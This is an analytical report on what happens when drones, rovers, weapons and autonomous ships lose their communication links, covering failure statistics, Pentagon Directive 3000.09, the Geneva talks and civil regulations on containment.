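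In a 2010 user test, a small Army reconnaissance drone had 19 system aborts, of which DOT&E thought three might be due to a lost link. The drone averaged 3.11 hours between aborts, so the test covered about 59 hours of operation. If lost links caused all three, they caused roughly one abort per 20 hours. With only three events, the true rate could be anywhere from about one per 7 hours to one per 95. The count leaves out any lost link that recovered without ending the mission.

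In a CAA survey of private drone owners in the UK, 26% said they had lost a drone. About half of these losses were due to battery loss, poor signal or a technical failure. The AAIB applied these figures to the 106,000 registered operators and estimated that at least 13,800 drones had crashed or come down without control. The estimate supports the AAIB's case for better safety standards, but it doesn't give a rate for lost links. The survey grouped poor signal with battery loss and technical failure, and owners may have been describing anything from one flight to many years of flying.

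### Why accident reports cannot give a success rate

To work out how often a limit fails, an analyst needs two numbers:

failure rate = times the limit failed / times it was needed

Accident reports provide some of the failures and almost none of the occasions when a limit was needed. The Navy's Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours by August 2010, with one widely reported failure of the return procedure. What this implies depends on how often the aircraft lost their links for long enough to trigger the procedure:

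| Assumed rate of lost links | Lost links in 1,000 hours | Failure rate of the return procedure |
|---|---|---|
| One per 100 hours | 10 | 10% |
| One per 20 hours | 50 | 2% |
| One per 2 hours | 500 | 0.2% |

The middle row uses the Army drone's rate, which may be quite wrong for the Fire Scout. Even if 50 were correct, a single failure would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 11%.

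The count of failures is unreliable too. The Airspeeder's pilot repeatedly broke the speed limit before losing control, which the AAIB discovered only by tracking ground features in the video. It concluded that the CAA would never have known about these breaches if the display had ended normally. The company also didn't report the previous day's hard landing, although the rules required it to. In its report on the crash, which arrived 48 days after the event, the company said the crew had chosen not to use the kill switch because the aircraft was over the crowd. The chief pilot later confirmed that this was not what had happened.

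If a drone loses its link, returns home and lands safely, its limits have worked, but its crew may log an aborted mission. Comparing drones by abort rate might therefore favor one that ignored its limits. Some of the Halyburton's nine aborted missions may have been safe returns of this kind, but the published total doesn't separate them from aborts caused by broken components.

Routine logs could provide the missing number if they recorded every lost link and its length, whether the fallback behaviour started, and whether the robot stayed inside its other limits until contact resumed. The AAIB recommended that the CAA require recorders on drones that operate under its authorisations, so that operators could demonstrate compliance. The CAA said it had made significant progress on the AAIB report's recommendations, according to ARPAS-UK's *CAA response to the Airspeeder Incident*. Recorders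 would help only if somebody also collected the logs from uneventful flights.

### Mars rovers between contacts

NASA's rover teams have records of uneventful drives. A Mars rover normally receives its commands in batches and drives without supervision until the next contact. It then returns data about the drive, whether or not anything went wrong, so engineers know how many drives it attempted and how many ended early.

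Planners on Earth study images of the ground, choose waypoints for the Perseverance rover, and draw keep-out zones around hazards such as soft sand. They can also draw a keep-in zone, and they limit how far the rover may tilt and how much its wheels may slip. The team simulates and reviews the commands before sending them. Within these boundaries, the rover photographs the terrain as it moves, works out which ground is safe, and picks its own path. If it is about to exceed a limit or can't find a safe path, it stops and waits for new commands.

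Autonomous driving has worked well over long distances on Mars. Perseverance drove 17.7 kilometres in its first Martian year (nearly two Earth years), and its engineers reported that its navigation software assessed the terrain for 88% of that distance. The rover drove up to about 700 metres at a stretch without human review.

NASA has since tried giving some of the planners' work to AI. According to NASA JPL, Perseverance made two drives in December 2025, of 210 and 246 metres, along waypoints that a generative AI model had chosen from orbital images. Engineers tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover before sending them, so a bad waypoint would have reached Perseverance only if their checks had missed it. Two drives are far too few to judge how reliable such a planner is.

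Relying on limits is relatively safe on Mars because a rover can nearly always stop safely, and there are no people or traffic to endanger. Rover planners also have hours to consider a drive that may last only an hour or two. But they can draw keep-out zones only around hazards they have recognised. In 2009 an older rover, Spirit, broke through a crust that hid soft sand, and NASA never got it out.

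### Drones that continue in Ukraine

Stopping is a much less attractive fallback in the war in Ukraine, where both sides jam radio links so heavily that a drone that turned back whenever it lost contact might rarely finish a mission. By August 2026, many drones could therefore continue to a target that a person had chosen before the link failed.

This is a narrow form of autonomy, since a person still selects the target and the machine completes an attack that has already begun. Unlike in the Fire Scout's flight towards Washington, the operators want the aircraft to keep going. But if a civilian approaches the target after the link fails, or a soldier there tries to surrender, nobody can call the drone off. This risk is smaller when the outage covers only the last few seconds than when the drone has to search or travel for a long time. A limit on the time between the human decision and the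 attack would therefore be useful even where a return procedure would not.

Evidence on how well these drones keep to the chosen target is poor. Manufacturers and armed forces have reasons to publicise successful strikes and keep failures secret. Many of the drones destroy themselves on impact, along with any log that could show whether the operator chose the wrong target or the software lost the right one.

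## What laws and directives require when the link fails

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Designers who put such a weapon on an unmanned vehicle had to make sure that it would not choose and attack new targets if its communications degraded or failed.

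Rules like this are evidence of which limits an institution wants, not of whether those limits work. The public knows little about how the Pentagon applies this directive. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review, the directive's strictest check. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or the Pentagon had waived it. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has still disclosed little on the subject.

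### From the 2012 text to the 2023 text

The lost-link sentence was a condition for easier approval, not a ban. A weapon that met it could go through the ordinary procurement process, while one that didn't needed approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. So even in 2012, the Pentagon could have approved a drone that picked its own targets after losing its link, if those officials had agreed.

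The Department of Defense kept the sentence when it made administrative changes to the original directive in 2017. Its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced that directive, omits the sentence.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or degraded link | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles must not choose new targets | No separate rule, though communications degradation is still a listed cause of failure |
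| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon can't keep to them | Stop, or "seek" an operator's input before continuing | Stop, or "obtain" an operator's input before continuing |
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that the weapon behaves as intended | To give "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Defence of crewed vehicles and bases, never selecting people as targets | Defence of uncrewed vehicles too, against materiel targets only |
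| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception, though a separate clause still requires a legal review |

One official told the Department of Defense's news service that the new version was "a clarification, not a major change". That is mostly true of the rules for lost links. Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode intended for autonomous operation. A drone designed to choose its own targets once the link fails has such a mode, so it still needs the review.

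The 2023 text is weaker on unintended behaviour. Designers no longer have to address this failure by name, so a drone that might start choosing targets because of a software fault falls under the general duty to minimise failures. The department also loosened that duty. Designers must reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but they don't have to minimise that risk by having the weapon never engage.

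The new reference to geographic area also makes the 2023 text stronger. A weapon that can't finish an engagement within its limits has to stop or get an operator's input, and without a link it can only stop. In effect, the department requires a constraint exit combined with a permission gate. But it sets no figures for the limits. They have to match what the commander intends, so a commander who allows ten hours over a whole province can comply as fully as one who allows ten minutes over a single road.

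The exemption for supervised defensive weapons requires that an operator be able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon system fails. The department counts communications degradation as a possible cause of failure, so a gun that defends an uncrewed boat and keeps firing after its supervisor loses contact would seem to fall outside the exemption. The department doesn't say this explicitly, and it matters more now that the exemption covers vehicles with nobody on board to take over.

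Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed robots, so its requirements do not apply when a survey vehicle like the Bluefin-21 loses its link.

### Human judgement without a human in the loop

Both versions of the directive require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control. Contrary to a common belief, the directive does not always require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who selects each target. A commander could exercise the required judgement hours before an attack, by choosing the area and the time limit.

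US policy doesn't prohibit weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. Most need senior review, which the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive in cases of urgent military need. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report such waivers, and to report annually until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

Official statements about current practice cause some of the confusion. In *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a Pentagon official says that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The report also describes a targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that raises the possibility that the speed of future warfare will require "completely autonomous systems". The official was describing current practice, which the Pentagon could change without violating the directive.

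Lost links are also a major reason to want such weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that supporters expect them to work where communications are too poor for other systems. The 2012 sentence addressed a danger that arises in those same conditions.

### Continuing to a target chosen earlier

If an operator selects a particular tank, the link fails, and the drone flies on and attacks it, lawyers could read the directive as either permitting or prohibiting the attack.

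On the permissive reading, the drone complies even with the 2012 sentence, because that sentence prohibits only targets that no operator has selected, and the operator selected this target before she lost the link. Both versions also classify "fire and forget" missiles, and weapons that guide themselves to a selected target at the end of their flight, as semi-autonomous.

On the stricter reading, the operator selected the tank in the circumstances she could see, and her choice no longer applies if they change. Both versions require the operator to retain control over the decision to select targets, and an operator who can no longer cancel an attack has arguably lost some of that control. The drone may also lose sight of the tank and have to find it again. In 2012 the Department of Defense defined target selection as the determination that a target is to be engaged, and the operator had already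 made that determination. In 2023 the department changed the definition to the identification of a target for engagement. A drone that has to decide which of two similar tanks is the right one comes close to identifying the target itself.

The permissive reading fits the wording better. Both versions let a semi-autonomous weapon identify and track potential targets, and a rule that every attack must remain cancellable would exclude the fire-and-forget missiles that the directive expressly includes. But the 2023 text narrows what an operator can select in advance. A specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, counts as a selection, but a general class, such as "any tank of this model", does not. A drone that searches for any tank of a given model after the link fails is therefore an autonomous weapon under either reading.

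The stricter reading is more persuasive about what the operator can know. As with the Ukrainian drones, the risk to bystanders grows with the length of the outage. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 7 metres in five seconds and 840 metres in ten minutes. The law of war also requires attackers to call off an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military, and an operator without a link can learn very little about the target. Neither version sets a maximum time between selection and attack. Such a limit would address most of the concerns behind the stricter reading without ruling out weapons that finish an attack within seconds.

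The Pentagon has had a chance to add one. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, or by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, but telling them does not make the change public. Anyone who relies on the 2023 text should check whether a newer one has replaced it.

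In the memorandum, the White House seeks to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also wants military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. An operator who has lost the link can do neither, so a weapon out of contact could meet that definition only if on-board monitoring and an automatic stop count. An update to the directive could specify whether they do.

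US Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether the 90-day deadline left time to analyse the risks to American troops, and asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire. A Senate panel has approved its own rules on autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. In 2023 their group of experts agreed that, when necessary, states should limit the types of target a weapon can engage, and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that sets similar limits and bans both autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict.

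As with Arkin's ethical governor, a weapon without a link could enforce limits on time and place far more easily than a limit on target type. A simple counter could also enforce a limit on scale, if scale means the number of attacks. The ICRC's proposal makes target type easier to judge by limiting targets to objects that are military by nature and use to places without civilians, but someone must still know where civilians are.

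An invented example shows how much depends on the numbers. Suppose one civilian vehicle enters each square kilometre of a region every ten hours. The expected number that enter the weapon's area while it is active is

vehicles = rate × area × time

For a weapon confined to a radius of 1 kilometre for an hour, this is about 0.3. For a radius of 10 kilometres and ten hours it is about 314, a thousand times as many, because the area is a hundred times larger and the duration ten times longer. A treaty that required limits on area and duration but set no maximum for either would permit both weapons.

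States that resist binding limits can reasonably reply that no single time limit suits every case. An hour may be modest in the open ocean and far too long in a city. The US government argued in a 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that the appropriate level of human judgement can differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions within one weapon. Another American paper from that year argued that automated targeting can strike more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Russia and India have also opposed a new treaty, and Russia maintains that existing law is enough.

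The argument about flexibility is stronger against fixed numbers than against the limits themselves. A treaty could require each state to set and record a maximum time and area for every mission, but let the commander choose the figures. The claim about accuracy doesn't count against this requirement either, since an accurate weapon can also have a timer. Verification is a harder problem because a government can inspect an opponent's missile from the outside but can't see whether the software contains a 30-minute limit, and the opponent could remove the limit with an update.

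About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a preemptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Many more countries want the talks to continue. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations. But the Geneva group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. The group is due to report to a review conference in November 2026.

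By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed a non-binding political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which the US State Department had issued a year earlier.

### Civil drones and ships

Civil regulators can usually require a robot to end its mission when the link fails, because interrupting a parcel delivery does less harm than interrupting a military operation. In August 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, a set of standing rules for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. Such flights have mostly needed case-by-case approval.

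The FAA's proposal would require manufacturers to design aircraft that carry out a predetermined action by themselves when they lose contact, and to declare, based on tests, that the aircraft meet accepted standards. The people in charge of a flight would supervise it and give high-level commands instead of steering, which would in effect make supervisory control a legal requirement.

Operators would also share their planned routes through automated traffic services so that drones can avoid one another. Other airspace users need the fallback route as well as the planned one, as air traffic controllers did in the FAA's simulations. The FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review in July 2026, and its terms may differ from the proposal's.

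European regulators put more weight on the boundary. Even some small consumer drones must have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or to end the flight with less danger to others. For riskier flights, operators have to show that they can contain the drone. Under the basic requirement, no probable failure may take it outside its approved volume. Near crowds and other sensitive areas, European guidance has set an enhanced requirement with two main conditions:

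- The drone must leave its approved volume less than once in 10,000 flight hours.
- No single failure may take it beyond the safety buffer around that volume.

A newer version of the method grades containment as low, medium or high, but an operator can use the old figure to work out how reliable a lost-link response must be. Suppose a drone loses its link once every 20 hours, roughly the rate for the US Army's small reconnaissance drone in 2010. It would lose its link 500 times in 10,000 hours, so its response would have to fail to contain it in fewer than one in 500 lost links, even if nothing else ever took it out of bounds.

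A manufacturer would struggle to show this for a new design through flight tests alone. Demonstrating the rate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 flight hours with no exits. One drone flying ten hours a day would need more than eight years, though a fleet of 50 could do it in two months. Regulators therefore accept analysis as well as test data.

An aircraft can also meet the single-failure condition on paper yet be one fault away from escape, if its backup has already failed unnoticed. The Airspeeder that crashed near Chichester might have met the condition, since it escaped only after both its control link and its kill switch had failed, but the switch could have failed earlier without anyone noticing. The condition therefore protects people only if someone checks the backup regularly.

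The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been developing a code for autonomous cargo ships. It planned to adopt a voluntary version in May 2026, with a mandatory one to take effect in 2032. The drafts require a ship's owner to define the conditions in which the ship can operate safely. If the ship can no longer stay within those conditions, it must enter a fallback state planned in advance. The drafts also require every ship to have a human master, who may be ashore but must be able to intervene.

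A master ashore can't intervene during an outage, so the master's authority is limited to the fallback states chosen beforehand. One state is unlikely to be enough, because stopping may be sensible in open water but dangerous in a narrow channel, where a large ship can drift aground or block other traffic. The existing signals don't fit the case well either. A ship that can't manoeuvre shows two red lights, one above the other, but a ship that has lost contact with its master may still be steering itself, and nearby crews would want to know that.

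### Who answers for an approved limit that was inadequate

If a weapon breaks a limit, investigators can look for a fault in its design, its maintenance or the way the crew used it. Responsibility is harder to assign when the weapon stays within its limits. For example, a commander might approve a keep-in zone on a map that leaves out a new camp for displaced people. The weapon could then lose its link, stay inside the zone and kill people in the camp.

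The Naval Postgraduate School's group hopes that a clear mission order will let one person answer for such an outcome, but the Department of Defense's directive assigns responsibility to more people. Everyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Before the weapon is fielded, senior reviewers must also verify its testing, training and legal review. The commander may have relied on a mapping office, and the reviewers may have relied on tests in places with accurate maps. If all of them took reasonable care, the directive does not establish who is to blame.

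Criminal law probably wouldn't supply one either. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and an honest mistake about a map involves neither. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent crimes that they should have known their subordinates were committing, but a robot can't commit a crime, so that doctrine fits badly. A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, but an attack that was reasonable given the information available may not be a violation.

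That leaves the armed forces to judge themselves. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, assess a memorandum that places accountability for military AI within the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The White House also specifies that the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court, so the families in the camp could not sue under it. Their best hope of an explanation would be a record of who chose the zone, which map that person used and when they last checked it. The 2023 directive helps a little, because it requires data sources that the relevant personnel can audit.

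The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which troops depend. A supplier that thought a limit was too loose could warn the military but could not keep a remote switch to enforce a tighter one. It would be hard to hold the supplier responsible for the commander's choice of zone, though it could still be at fault if it had concealed how badly the weapon performed with outdated maps.

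Civil law often imposes liability without proof of fault. In the UK, the owner of an aircraft is generally liable for damage it does on the ground, even if nobody can prove negligence. If the Airspeeder had hit one of the occupied houses 40 metres away, the regulator's approval of the flight and its limits would not have excused the owner. European rules in force in Britain at the time also required insurance for an aircraft of that weight. The householders would probably have received compensation without having to show whether the company or the regulator had chosen the limits badly.
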